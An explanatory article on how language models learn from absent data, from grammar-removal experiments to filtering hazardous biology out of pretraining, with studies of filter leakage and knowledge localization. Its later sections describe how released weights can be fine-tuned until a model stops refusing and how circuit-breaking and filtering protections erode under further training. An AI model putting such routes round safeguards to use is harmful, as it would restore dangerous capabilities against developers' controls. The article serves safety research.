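Telling what is false from what is missing by accident is easy where there is a pattern, as in spelling, but birthdays follow no pattern. If somebody's birthday isn't in the training text, all 365 dates are equally absent, 364 because they are false and one by accident. *Last* and *defenestrate* pose the same problem, but there a model can learn from similar verbs.

Kalai and colleagues estimate the damage from facts that appear exactly once, using an idea of Alan Turing's. If many of the facts in a sample appear only once, there are probably many more that the sample missed. For arbitrary facts of this sort, with probability of at least 99 per cent,

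error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, E is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, N is the number of examples, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. With s = 0.2, E = 364 and 100 million examples, the middle terms take off only 0.02, so a well-calibrated model errs at least 18 per cent of the time.

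The result depends on calibration, which ordinary pretraining encourages. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would predict text poorly. The result also covers only arbitrary facts. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) found no statistical reason for pretraining to cause errors about facts that tend to appear more than once, or about systematic facts such as sums.

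The names of chess openings are largely arbitrary, since nothing in the rules connects "Sicilian" with c5. A model that never saw these names will tend to give a plausible wrong answer when asked about them, as it would if asked for a birthday it doesn't know. Counting facts that appear once in the training data wouldn't reveal this risk, because Turing's estimate assumes that facts are missing by chance, and a filter can remove every mention of a subject.

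### Negative evidence at every step?

Each update lowers the probability of every token except the one that occurs, so a language model receives negative evidence about continuations at every step. This is more than a child gets from adults who never correct mistakes. But the evidence does not distinguish ungrammatical tokens from acceptable ones that happened not to occur. When the text reads "An industrial park with several companies is located", the update lowers the probability of *are*, which would be ungrammatical, and also of *was*, which would be fine. *An Analysis of the Utility of Explicit Negative Examples* (2020) describes training that adds a copy of the sentence with *are* and treats it as an error, a signal that ordinary text lacks.

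Even without such labels, pretraining can teach a model more than which continuations are likely. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on the internal activity of six base models to tell 50,000 ordinary sentences from copies with tokens inserted, deleted or shuffled at random. The probe matched people's judgements of English grammar better than the models' own probabilities did. It was worse than those probabilities at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones, so it wasn't just measuring likelihood. A probe trained only on English also worked to some extent in other languages. On Swedish, with the largest Gemma model, it ranked the grammatical sentence above the ungrammatical one 83 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for probability.

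So the pushes can together teach a model to distinguish well-formed sentences from badly formed ones. But the probe learned from labels that the researchers supplied, and a signal that a probe can detect need not make the model decline anything. Grammar is also the most favourable case, because nearly every sentence gives the model a chance to get agreement or word order wrong and then shows it the correct form. The model gets no such correction on a subject that has been removed from its training data. A base model that has never seen a request for instructions on making a poison will draw on the most similar text it has seen, such as recipes and manuals, where a request for instructions is usually followed by instructions.

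## Language models trained with sentence types removed

During training, a missing form should lose probability wherever it could have appeared but didn't, and regain some of it from similar text. Only an experiment can show which effect is larger. Researchers can train a language model on text that never uses *drop* in the passive, though they could not raise a child that way. In controlled rearing, they train otherwise identical models on versions of a corpus that differ only in chosen sentences, so any consistent difference between the models must come from those sentences. Each model starts from random weights, which affect the result a little, so researchers usually train three to five models on each version and compare the averages.

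Finding every example of a construction is difficult. Yao, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *Both Direct and Indirect Evidence Contribute to Dative Alternation Preferences*, removed sentences like "I gave the dog a bone" and "I gave a bone to the dog" from a corpus of 88 million words. They read 4,000 of the remaining sentences and found one that their program should have removed, which suggested that about 2,250 were left in the whole corpus. To offset these, they added about as many sentences showing the opposite pattern. Removal also leaves the model with less text, so Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, repeated other sentences from the same corpus to make up the loss.

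### Cutting the passives of *drop*

Leong and Linzen first checked that an ordinary model learns which verbs sound wrong in the passive. English speakers rated 140 pairs of active and passive sentences from 0 to 100. On average, they rated the passive 61.9 points lower than the active for verbs of duration, such as *last*, and 8.9 points lower for action verbs, such as *push*.

They then trained five models on 100 million words of web text, roughly what an English speaker has heard by adolescence. The models used the design of the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million weights. For each pair of sentences, the researchers compared the two log probabilities in the same way as the ratings. The models' gap between active and passive for each verb closely matched the gap in people's ratings (r = 0.91, where 1 is a perfect match). The ratio of actives to passives in the text predicted people's ratings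 less well (r = 0.62), so the models had learned more than this ratio.

Agreement was weaker for individual sentence pairs (0.65) and for an older set of 475 verbs (0.42), although people's ratings of that set were also less consistent. The verbs in the main test that readily allow the passive were all fairly common, and the training data probably included many passive uses of them, so the result doesn't show that a model would accept the passive of a rare verb such as *defenestrate*.

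Leong and Linzen tested whether the ratio of active to passive sentences itself matters by changing the training data to give *drop* a ratio like that of *last*. They kept nearly all of the active sentences with *drop* but only 18 of its 1,146 passives, which left about 181 actives for every passive, and trained five new models on the altered corpus. They did the same for every pairing of four ordinary verbs with three that resist the passive (*last*, *cost* and *resemble*), which made twelve altered corpora.

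In all twelve, the gap between active and passive grew by 2 to 4 points of log probability for the altered verb, while other verbs hardly changed. The altered verb became as bad in the passive as the verb it imitated only once, and that was because the passive of *resemble* had unexpectedly improved.

These points are on a different scale from the 0-to-100 one that people used. If they are natural logarithms, as is usual, a shift of 2 makes the passive about 7 times less probable relative to the active, and a shift of 4 about 55 times less probable. The passives of *drop* had become 63 times rarer relative to its actives, so a model that reproduced the frequencies in its text would shift by ln 63, or about 4.1. The models therefore shifted about as much as the change in frequency predicts, or somewhat less. Something besides rarity must explain the rest of the low score for the passive of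 *last*.

A verb's meaning may help a model learn that the verb has no passive. Passives suit verbs that describe something happening to the object, as when somebody drops a cup, but nothing happens to the hour when a meeting lasts an hour. To test the role of meaning, Leong and Linzen took active sentences with ordinary action verbs and replaced those verbs with *last*, *cost* or *resemble*. In one, a pilot "lasted it into the water". They added no passives, and they removed enough of the original sentences containing each of the three verbs to keep its frequency the same.

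Replacing 70 per cent of a verb's active sentences shrank the gap in acceptability between active and passive by 2.5 points on average, compared with 0.2 for verbs whose sentences were left unchanged. The gap shrank consistently for *cost* and *resemble* but not for *last*, perhaps because most uses of *last* have no object and so were not replaced. The passives were as rare as before, but the changes to the active sentences made them more acceptable by providing indirect positive evidence.

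### A new verb with no passives

In their last experiment, Leong and Linzen tested a verb with no passives in the training data, rather than eighteen. They invented the verb and put it in up to 2,000 active sentences generated with GPT-4o, a much larger model from OpenAI. For example, the new verb might replace *robbed* in "The thief robbed the jewelry store". The more of these sentences the models were trained on, the wider the gap between the verb's active and passive sentences became (χ² = 74.25, p < 0.001), as entrenchment predicts.

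But the passive sentences also became more probable, though more slowly than the active ones. At around 1,000 occurrences, sentences with the new verb scored about as well as the same sentences with their original verbs.

In these models, a thousand active sentences with a verb, and no passive ones, made the verb's passive more probable than it had been at the start. By the reasoning about expected counts, they should have been strong evidence against the passive. But a model gives a low probability everywhere to a word it has never seen, and each active sentence showed that the verb exists and takes an object. Most English verbs that take an object also have a passive.

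Leong and Linzen also expected the passive to be more acceptable if the new verb had appeared in sentences where something happens to the object. The gap in acceptability between active and passive sentences was instead slightly wider after such sentences (p = 0.049). They count this as support for the role of meaning, although it is the opposite of their prediction.

### Verbs with and without a competitor

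Learners in the experiments with invented languages relied on preemption rather than entrenchment. In *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) looked for the same difference in 14 existing models of up to 70 billion weights.

The researchers studied 120 English verbs, 80 of them verbs like *give* and *donate*. For each verb, they compared a usual sentence, such as "She donated the paintings to the museum", with an unusual one, such as "She donated the museum the paintings". They measured each word's surprisal, the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability, which is 1 bit for a probability of one-half and 2 bits for one-quarter. They then averaged surprisal over the words of each sentence and subtracted the usual sentence's average from the unusual one's.

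In LLaMA-2 7B, a Meta model with 7 billion weights, the difference matched people's preferences well across the 80 verbs (r = 0.79). The preferences came from an earlier study with 50,000 judgments. Larger models tended to match people better. In the Pythia family, whose models share a design and training text, the correlation rose from 0.52 at 160 million weights to 0.78 at 12 billion.

To separate preemption from entrenchment, Guo and colleagues chose 20 verbs that have an established alternative, such as *donate*, and 20 that don't, such as *swim*, with the two groups equally common overall. For LLaMA-2 7B, the difference between the unusual and usual sentences was 2.36 bits per word for verbs with an alternative and 0.91 for verbs without one. This means the words of the unusual sentence were on average about one-fifth as probable as those of the usual sentence in the first group, and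 about half as probable in the second. If only a verb's total frequency mattered, the difference should have been about the same in both groups.

Part of this result follows from the choice of verbs. A verb counted as having a competitor if one alternative made up at least 60 per cent of its relevant uses. It counted as lacking one if no construction made up more than 45 per cent, or if there was no clear equivalent. A model that only reproduces frequencies will show a bigger difference between two sentences when one is of a much more common type.

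Guo and colleagues also tried to change the preference directly. They fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on sets of 5,000 sentences that contained ten verbs in different proportions, and repeated this with five random seeds. The table shows how much the difference between the unusual and the usual sentence changed.

| Sentences used for fine-tuning | Change in bits per word |
|---|---|
| The usual form made three times as frequent | +0.73 |
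| Both forms equally frequent | −0.43 |
| The unusual form made three times as frequent | −0.29 |
| Other verbs, with balanced sentences | +0.03 |

Tripling the usual form had a larger effect than tripling the unusual one. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that the usual form suppresses the unusual one, because they would expect a model that only tracked frequency to move equally far in both directions. They acknowledge that the difference could also arise because GPT-2 already favoured the usual form after pretraining, and that adjusting a pretrained model doesn't recreate how it first acquired the preference.

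### The dispute over measurement

Wang and colleagues, whose "laughed me" finding is described above, instead removed the competing sentences before training. Their models had 115 million weights and learned from 26 million words of CHILDES, a collection of transcribed conversations between children and their caregivers. They reduced every verb to its basic form, so *laughed* and *laughing* both counted as *laugh*.

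The study tested six verbs that normally take no object: *go*, *laugh*, *cry*, *sleep*, *sneeze* and *smile*. Models trained on the whole collection gave higher probabilities to sentences like "Tommy make Mary laugh" than to sentences like "Tommy laugh Mary". For verbs such as *hit* and *push*, they gave higher probabilities to the sentences without *make*, so the first result wasn't due to a general bias towards sentences with *make*.

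The researchers then made two altered collections for each verb. *Laugh* occurs 1,781 times in the original, including 99 times in sentences like "made me laugh". One version lacked these 99 sentences, and the other lacked 99 other uses of *laugh*, such as "he is laughing". The verb was equally common in both, so simple entrenchment predicts no difference between models trained on them. Preemption predicts that "laughed me" will be more probable for models trained without "made me laugh", the phrase that would otherwise preempt it, but for most of the verbs it was less probable.

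Wang and colleagues suggest that the models learned how similar the two constructions are but not that they compete. English speakers say both "She boiled the water" and "She got the water to boil", and use *melt*, *move* and *grow* in both ways. If training has linked the constructions through such verbs, every "made me laugh" also raises the probability of "laughed me".

The researchers also scored both kinds of sentence before and after each training step that included a sentence like "made me laugh". The two scores usually rose or fell together, whereas preemption predicts that they would diverge. This is weaker evidence than the retraining, because each step also covered thousands of other tokens and the two test sentences share nearly all their words.

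When Wang and colleagues removed the construction for every verb, 7,452 sentences in all, sentences like "laughed me" became slightly more probable than when they removed the same number of other sentences. This might have happened because the models also lost the link through *boil* and similar verbs. But the effect was nearly as large for most of the six verbs, though not for *laugh*, when the researchers removed the construction only for verbs that take no object and kept sentences like "got the water to boil". The models may therefore have learned a weak form of preemption from a whole class of verbs, although researchers usually describe preemption in people as happening verb by verb.

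According to Wang and colleagues, Guo and colleagues found clear preemption because they measured the difference between the two forms. Some invented figures show the problem:

| | Surprisal of "laughed me" | Surprisal of "made me laugh" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 10 bits | 6 bits | 4 bits |
| After more sentences like "made me laugh" | 9 bits | 3 bits | 6 bits |

Both forms have become more probable, and the difference has grown only because "made me laugh" gained more than "laughed me". Fine-tuning a model on the usual form naturally makes that form more probable, so the larger difference only looks like stronger preemption. When Wang and colleagues applied the difference measure to their own models, *go*, *laugh* and *sneeze* appeared to show preemption, although keeping the competing sentences had made the unusual ones more probable.

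The objection is sound if we want to know whether a learner comes to rule a form out. It matters less if we want to know which of two forms a speaker will choose, because that choice depends on the difference between the two. The objection also applies to Leong and Linzen's invented verb, where the gap widened while both scores rose. It barely applies to their experiment with *drop*, because they kept nearly all the active sentences, so most of the change must have come from the passive.

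The retraining has weaknesses too. The collection contains only 31 sentences in which one person makes another sneeze, and 15 in which one person makes another smile. When the researchers repeated the experiment with ordinary word forms and a different way of dividing words into tokens, the results for these two verbs reversed. The training data also contained only the words of each conversation, not the scene that prompted them, so it often gave little sign that a situation called for the missing form.

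Neither side disputes that models, like people, rank "made me laugh" above "laughed me". They disagree about whether training on "made me laugh" causes models to rank "laughed me" lower. Together with the results for *drop*, the conflict suggests that a form's absence from training data can lower its probability, but related text can raise it at the same time, even text that linguists would count as evidence against the form.

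### How related text fills a gap

Misra and Mahowald chose a construction rare enough to remove completely, as in "a beautiful five days", where the singular *a* goes with a plural noun and the adjective comes before the number. They found 2,448 such phrases among 11.5 million utterances in a corpus of 100 million words.

A model passed an item only if it scored the correct phrase, such as "a beautiful five days", above all four faulty versions, which for this example would be "a five beautiful days", "beautiful five days", "a five days" and "a beautiful days". Guessing would succeed 6.25 per cent of the time. Models trained on the full corpus passed about 70 per cent of the items, and models trained without any of the 2,448 phrases passed 47 per cent. Simple models that only counted sequences of up to four words passed none. Removing the phrases lowered the pass rate, but the models still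 learned much of the construction without them.

The researchers also replaced the phrases with scrambled ones such as "five beautiful a days". Models trained on this data passed 37 per cent of the tests on the scrambled pattern, which appeared often in the data, and about 43 per cent of those on the normal pattern, which never appeared. Models can thus do better on an absent form that fits the rest of the language than on a frequent one that doesn't.

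To find out what the models were relying on, Misra and Mahowald also removed other phrases. The scores fell further without phrases like "a few days" and "five miles is a long way to go", in which English treats a plural quantity as a single thing. Adjectives normally follow *a* or *an* about 15 times as often as numbers do, and the scores also fell when the researchers evened this out. Removing a comparable amount of random text lowered the scores less. Removing phrases like "the beautiful five days", which seem most similar to the missing construction, made almost no difference.

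English speakers reject "a blue five pencils" because blueness belongs to each pencil and not to the group of five. Models trained without any phrases of this form also gave lower scores to those with adjectives like *blue* than to those with adjectives like *beautiful*, so they had learned something about the construction's limits from other, related sentences.

*Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) applies the same idea to a range of constructions, under the name Filtered Corpus Training. For each one, it removes every sentence containing the construction, trains a new model, and tests whether the model can tell grammatical examples from ungrammatical ones. One construction is a subject with a prepositional phrase attached, as in "the keys to the cabinet". The filtering had only a small effect on grammaticality judgments in both kinds of model tested.

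*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* measures how much models depend on the related sentences. Retraining without the most influential ones lowered accuracy by a median of 12 percentage points more than retraining without random ones. For the five constructions with enough direct examples to compare, it also lowered accuracy more than removing an equal number of those examples. One of the influential sentences was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves". It helped models prefer *themselves* to *itself* in a test sentence about patients who "didn't investigate themselves", where a longer phrase separated the subject from the verb.

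The influential sentences resembled the tests more in structure than in vocabulary. They matched parts of the missing construction's structural description at a median of 4.7 times the rate of random sentences. Removing sentences that shared many words with the tests lowered accuracy less. The drops in accuracy were generally largest for constructions that the models had barely learned.

Models don't always generalise this well. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* cites several constructions for which generalisation fails, and it describes the generalisation reported in *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* as weak.

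Yao and colleagues found that contrary examples changed language models' behaviour more than missing ones did. English speakers tend to put the shorter phrase first, so they would rather say "She gave it to the boy who signed up for class" than "She gave the boy who signed up for class it". Models trained without any sentences of this kind still showed the preference. When the researchers kept the sentences but reversed the order of the phrases in each, the preference disappeared.

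The surviving preference seems to come from the rest of the language, where short phrases also tend to come first. To test this, Yao and colleagues removed the sentences about giving, reordered the phrases in all the remaining text by length, and trained more models on the result. The models favoured putting the shorter phrase first if the training text had short phrases first, and gradually lost this preference as more of the text had long ones first.

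### Larger models and missing subjects

The models in the retraining experiments had between 67 and 125 million weights, and none were trained on more than about 100 million words. Commercial models are far larger and are trained on far more text. Leong and Linzen point out that more text gives a model more indirect evidence, which should help it fill gaps. But more text also contains more places where a missing form could have appeared but didn't. None of these studies measured which effect grows faster. Guo and colleagues found that the largest models they tested matched human preferences best, but they didn't remove anything from those models' pretraining text.

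*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* cites findings that training data tends to affect small and large models in similar ways, and that the text with the most influence on larger models tends to share fewer words with the test. If the second finding also holds for dangerous subjects, keyword searches will be a poor way to find all the text a large model could learn them from.

After its passive sentences were removed, *drop* still appeared in thousands of active sentences, so the training data still contained places where the passive might have occurred. Filtering out whole documents about a subject leaves few such places.

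A removed subject may also be harder to recover than a removed sentence type. "A beautiful five days" combines common words according to patterns that occur throughout English. Similarly, a model that has learned the rules of chess and read many games might work out why an opening move is good, but it couldn't work out the opening's name. How much of a removed subject a model can recover therefore depends on how much of it follows from the remaining text, and the grammar experiments can't show how much does.

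These studies also measured only the probability the models assigned to a sentence, not whether a model refused anything. A base model that gives "laughed me" a low probability will still continue a story that contains it.

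## Removing a subject from training data, and how the knowledge can return

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained models on data filtered to remove biology that could be relevant to weapons, to test how well this can keep a whole subject out of a model.

### Models trained without hazardous biology

Their models had 6.9 billion weights, over 50 times as many as any model in the retraining experiments on grammar. Each trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion were web text, and the last 50 billion included a much larger share of scientific papers and of questions with answers. The filtered models trained on some of the remaining text slightly more than once, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

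To make the blocklist, the researchers had another language model pick out specialised terms from 15,231 papers on hazardous biology, and kept 6,178 of the terms. On a set of labelled documents, the list flagged 98 per cent of the hazardous ones, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless.

The strong filter, which used only the blocklist, removed 8.42 per cent of the web documents and 9.36 per cent of the documents in the final phase. The weak filter treated the web documents the same way, but in the final phase it sent flagged documents to a classifier and removed only 4.96 per cent of that phase's documents. Even with the classifier, it removed some unlikely documents, such as an encyclopedia article about a college basketball tournament cut short by the COVID-19 pandemic and a forum question about protecting software from reverse engineering.

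O'Brien and colleagues measured what the models knew with WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-option questions. The questions are fairly harmless and cover background knowledge that experts consider a reasonable stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Many can be answered without that knowledge. Always choosing the longest option scores 46 per cent, while random guessing should score 25 per cent. When three other models saw only the options, all three chose correctly on the same 405 questions. The researchers discarded those questions, which left 868.

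They also ran a harder version that doesn't show the model the four options together. The model's choice is the answer to which it assigns the highest probability after the question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on both versions and on general tests that have little to do with biology.

| Filter | Biology, options shown together | Biology, options scored separately | MMLU (57 school and university subjects) | Average of four general tests |
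|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Strong | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Weak | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Classifier used in both phases | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |

On the harder version, all three filters lowered the model's score to about the level of guessing. When the model could compare the options, the weak filter only halved the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing, from 18 points to 9. The filtered models probably still used clues in the wording of the options. On the 405 discarded questions, which have many such clues, the model with the strong filter scored 49 per cent.

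A filtered model might also do badly because the filter removed exam questions, leaving it unfamiliar with the format. To check, the researchers trained two finished models, one filtered and one unfiltered, on about 99,000 more multiple-choice documents, after removing any with blocklisted terms. The unfiltered model's score rose from 43.6 to 45.6 per cent and the filtered model's from 33.9 to 35.8. The gap hardly changed, so the filtered model did badly because it didn't know the answers.

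The set-up favours the filter in one respect, because the blocklist came from a collection of papers that includes those the test questions were based on. A developer who doesn't know what future users will ask can't target a filter so precisely.

The filters did little damage to the model's other abilities. The strong one lowered its MMLU score by 1.7 points, and the weak one barely lowered it. The model's average score was higher with the weak filter, mostly because of one test in which it guesses the last word of a passage. Scores on that test also jumped by 8 to 10 points when the researchers trained models on the extra exam questions, so they are too unstable to show that filtering improves a model. General tests could also miss a loss in a narrow field. The weak filter removed papers on Crohn's disease and hepatitis B, and a doctor using the model might notice the gap even if the average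 score didn't change.

### What the filtered models do with the missing material

So the models largely lacked knowledge of the subject. One can test whether they also avoided it by giving them the missing material. O'Brien and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 four-option questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but did almost as well as the unfiltered model when given the right one.

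That is how an ignorant reader behaves with a textbook, and how the model without chess openings would treat an opening manual.

The format of the test limits this conclusion, because the researchers counted the most probable option as the answer, so no model could refuse. None of the models had been through the training that teaches refusal either. But the test could detect a safeguard that responds to the subject itself. Circuit breaking, a kind of post-training, disrupts a model's internal activity when it processes hazardous text, and models with this safeguard did much worse on the questions even when the text they were given contained the answer. If filtering had taught models to avoid hazardous biology, the filtered models should have had some of the same trouble.

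The filtered models did slightly worse than the unfiltered one. Ignorance explains this at least as well as avoidance does, since a reader who knows some biology will get more out of a technical abstract than one who doesn't. O'Brien and colleagues similarly suggest that the best performance may need both the text and some prior knowledge.

The filter therefore didn't produce a prohibition as defined here. The models didn't recognise the subject as disallowed, and they used the material as soon as they had it.

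### An attempt to add false documents

Besides withholding information, the researchers tried teaching the models false information. They had Claude rewrite the hazardous papers in two ways. One version replaced names, numbers and technical terms with wrong ones that a non-expert would find plausible. The other kept the topic of each paragraph but filled it with jumbled high-school facts about cells. They then mixed these documents into the last phase of a filtered model's training.

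The false documents made the models slightly slower to learn the real material later, as measured by the multiple-choice test. They didn't help on the other measures, and they often raised the models' scores on hazardous biology, which is strange given that the information in them was false.

O'Brien and colleagues offer two explanations. Reading so much text that resembled biology may have made the models better at spotting which option sounds right. The false versions may also not have given the models any one belief to adopt, because Claude rewrote each paper separately and the results contradicted one another. If Claude gave the same bacterium one false name in the first paper and a different one in the second, a model trained on both would have no consistent error to repeat.

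Even if the model had absorbed the false papers, it would have given wrong answers confidently without learning that the subject was forbidden. A user could still have corrected it by pasting in a real paper.

### Smaller effects at Anthropic and OpenAI

Two studies by large AI companies found weaker effects. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe Anthropic's experiments on a wider subject, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained pairs of models on the same number of examples, one model on filtered text and the other on unfiltered text. Filtering lowered accuracy on questions about hazardous knowledge from 33.7 ± 0.4 to 30.8 ± 0.4 per cent. Guessing would again score 25 per cent, so the model's advantage over guessing fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Performance on general knowledge,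 prose and code did not fall significantly, and the results for mathematics were too noisy to interpret.

On the same scale, O'Brien and colleagues' weak filter removed half of the advantage when the options were shown together and about 84 per cent when they weren't. The two studies used different models and questions, so the comparison is rough. One likely reason for the difference is that O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much data, while Chen and colleagues chose a setting that didn't lower scores on any of the tests of harmless abilities.

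Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier can score well in tests and still filter poorly. They compared six ways of detecting hazardous text on documents written by a language model. Giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet written instructions on what to flag worked best, but running it on the whole corpus would have cost too much. A much smaller model trained on labelled examples came second and was affordable. They combined the two methods, applying the small model first, but models trained on the filtered text did slightly better on hazardous questions than models trained on unfiltered text. The researchers suspect this happened because real web documents differ from the artificial ones used in the comparison. A developer who checked only the classifier's accuracy would have chosen the wrong filter and found out only by training a model.

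OpenAI's evidence comes from gpt-oss, a model whose weights it published in August 2025. Before pretraining, the company filtered the text for harmful content, especially hazardous biology, and cut several biology datasets to about half their size. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an earlier OpenAI model whose biology data had not been cut in this way. Because the two models were about equally good at general tasks, the researchers expected o4-mini to be better at biology. After training both models not to refuse, they found that gpt-oss's performance in biology was about in line with its general ability. They conclude that filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

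This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because gpt-oss and o4-mini differ in more than their biology data, whereas the other two studies compared models that differed only in the filter. Halving a body of text is also very different from removing it. If a fact appears 100 times in the training text, a random cut by half leaves about 50 copies, which may be more than enough for a large model to learn it. Even a fact that appears twice has a three-in-four chance of keeping at least one copy. So OpenAI's result doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, where the filter removed nearly every document it could find. It does suggest that a developer gains little by removing only some of the text on a subject.

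### What developers report

It is hard to tell how many companies filter their training text thoroughly. Several have said that they remove hazardous material, but in 2025 O'Brien and colleagues found that none reported exactly what they removed, how much, or what difference it made. Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, attributes this to competition and copyright concerns. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), she calls the companies "incredibly secretive" and says they have the resources to do such studies themselves.

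Subject filters are still not routine. Reflection AI's more recent *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes a model with 501 billion weights, trained on 23.8 trillion tokens and released for anyone to download. The company removed duplicates, sexual and other unsuitable content, and personal data from the training data. The report lists detection of individual harms as part of future filtering. The company relied mainly on post-training to stop Beam from helping with weapons. In the company's own tests, Beam refused or redirected 88.9 per cent of harmful requests and complied with 81.5 per cent of harmless ones.

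Reflection AI judged that releasing Beam would not materially add to the risk from comparable open models. Beam could still have hazardous knowledge, because its refusals are learned behaviour added to whatever its training text taught it. Users have the weights, so they could try to remove those refusals.

### Documents that the filter misses

A filter can fail because a document has the wrong label or because a harmless-looking page contains a few hazardous paragraphs. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of such failures using documents whose correct labels they knew. They trained a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to keep it from learning Spanish. With a perfect filter, the model saw only English. They then let a known share of the Spanish stories through and measured how well the model predicted Spanish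 text.

The model's Spanish improved quickly when the filter missed even a few Spanish stories. A model learns a great deal from its first examples of a language, including the common words and their usual order, but little from the thousandth story. A filter that removes 99 per cent of the text can therefore remove much less than 99 per cent of the knowledge.

The problem may get worse for larger models trained on more text. If a corpus has 10,000 hazardous documents and the filter catches 98 per cent of them, as the blocklist did on labelled examples, it misses 200. In a corpus ten times as large with the same mixture, it misses 2,000. Larger models also tend to learn more from each example. Shilov and colleagues cite research on planted documents, where the number needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. Planted documents are written to have an effect, so ordinary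 ones may not work the same way. But if they do, a filter has to become more accurate as models and training sets grow to give the same protection.

Shilov and colleagues propose keeping the hazardous text in the training data but confining what the model learns from it to a small part of the network, an approach known as knowledge localization. They reserve that part before training begins. If the unwanted subject is Spanish, documents labelled as Spanish change only the reserved weights. The reserved part is switched off for documents labelled as English, so the model learns to work without it. Other documents can change any of the weights. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero.

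The advantage is that the deletion also removes most of what the model learns from unlabelled Spanish stories. The reserved part already handles Spanish by the time these stories appear in training, so most of the learning goes there. In one run, 20 per cent of the Spanish text was unlabelled, about 144 million tokens. After the deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1 per cent of the unlabelled amount. With an ordinary filter, the model would have learned from all 144 million. The proportion that leaked into the rest of the network also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

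A second experiment used real articles with imperfect labels. The researchers trained models with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. One filter dropped only articles labelled as biology. A stricter one also dropped medicine, chemistry, and articles about the earth and the environment, because these contain a good deal of biology. Knowledge localization left the model worse at predicting biology than either filter did, and it preserved more of the neighbouring subjects than the strict filter. But the model needed about 5 or 6 per cent more computation to reach the same general performance.

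All these models are tiny by current standards, and biology makes up nearly 4 per cent of the Wikipedia text, probably far more than the share of hazardous material on the web. The researchers also measured how well the models predicted text, which only indirectly indicates what somebody could do with their help. Localization, like filtering, is meant to leave a model ignorant of a subject, so Shilov and colleagues expect their models to use hazardous information if a user supplies it, as the filtered models did.

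### Working out what was left out

Even if a filter removes everything about a subject, a model may be able to infer some of what is missing from the text that remains. Models routinely do this with grammar. For example, they handled "a beautiful five days" without having seen any phrase like it. It is unclear how far this extends to facts.

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on documents that gave distances between well-known cities and a city identified only by a code name. One distance places the unknown city on a circle, a second usually narrows it to two points, and a third determines which is correct. After training, the model could say that the city was Paris and answer questions about it, without seeing the documents again or writing out any reasoning. This ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and with more complicated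 patterns.

So a developer can't assume that a fact is gone just because no document states it. But the model in this experiment had an easier task than a filtered model would. It already knew where Paris is and what people eat there, and only had to connect the code name with the city. If a filter had also removed everything about Paris, the distances would have given the model a location it knew nothing about.

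Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test. He would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could use that evidence to derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. A cut-off date is an unusually thorough filter, because nobody writing in 1911 could hint at a theory that didn't exist yet. The main danger is misdated text, such as an old book with a modern introduction.

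Passing the test would tell us less about facts that don't follow from anything else, like the names of chess openings. A model trained on text from before 1911 couldn't work out who won a battle in 1916, however good its physics. Much practical knowledge in science is also hard to deduce. People learned by trial and error which materials spoil a process and which supplier's version of a chemical works, and a clever reader can't work that out from a textbook. A model can deduce more about software. If it understands programs well, it can look for weaknesses in them even if it has never read about an attack.

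This makes it hard to accept the general objection that a capable model will work out whatever a filter removes. The objection also predicts that filtering should matter less as models grow, but experiments so far show the opposite. Rathi and Radford tested models of up to 1.8 billion weights and found that filtering individual tokens set larger models back more than smaller ones.

That finding concerns the gap between filtered and unfiltered models of the same size, which can widen while both models improve. Suppose, with invented scores, that a small model answers 40 per cent of medical questions correctly without a filter and 30 per cent with one, while a large model scores 80 and 50. The filter lowers the large model's score by 30 points and the small model's by only 10, but the large filtered model still answers more questions correctly than the small unfiltered one. For misuse, the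 filtered model's own score matters as well as the gap.

The models in these experiments are also much less capable than the best models. Beam has over 70 times as many weights as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, although it uses only about 23 billion per token. O'Brien and colleagues tested their models on single questions and gave them no chance to reason at length, run calculations or check their work. A model that can spend hours on a problem has more opportunity to reconstruct what it never read. The scaling result is a good reason to doubt that filters become useless as soon as models get larger, but it doesn't show how well filters work when a model can reason at length.

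### Further training

Anyone who has a model's weights can train it further, so refusals offer little protection once a developer releases the weights to the public. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss until it refused almost no unsafe requests, and it kept its general abilities.

O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models for up to 10,000 further steps on about 300 million tokens of the hazardous papers. The models' scores rose but remained noticeably below those of the original unfiltered model. Models protected by circuit breaking alone lost that protection after much less training.

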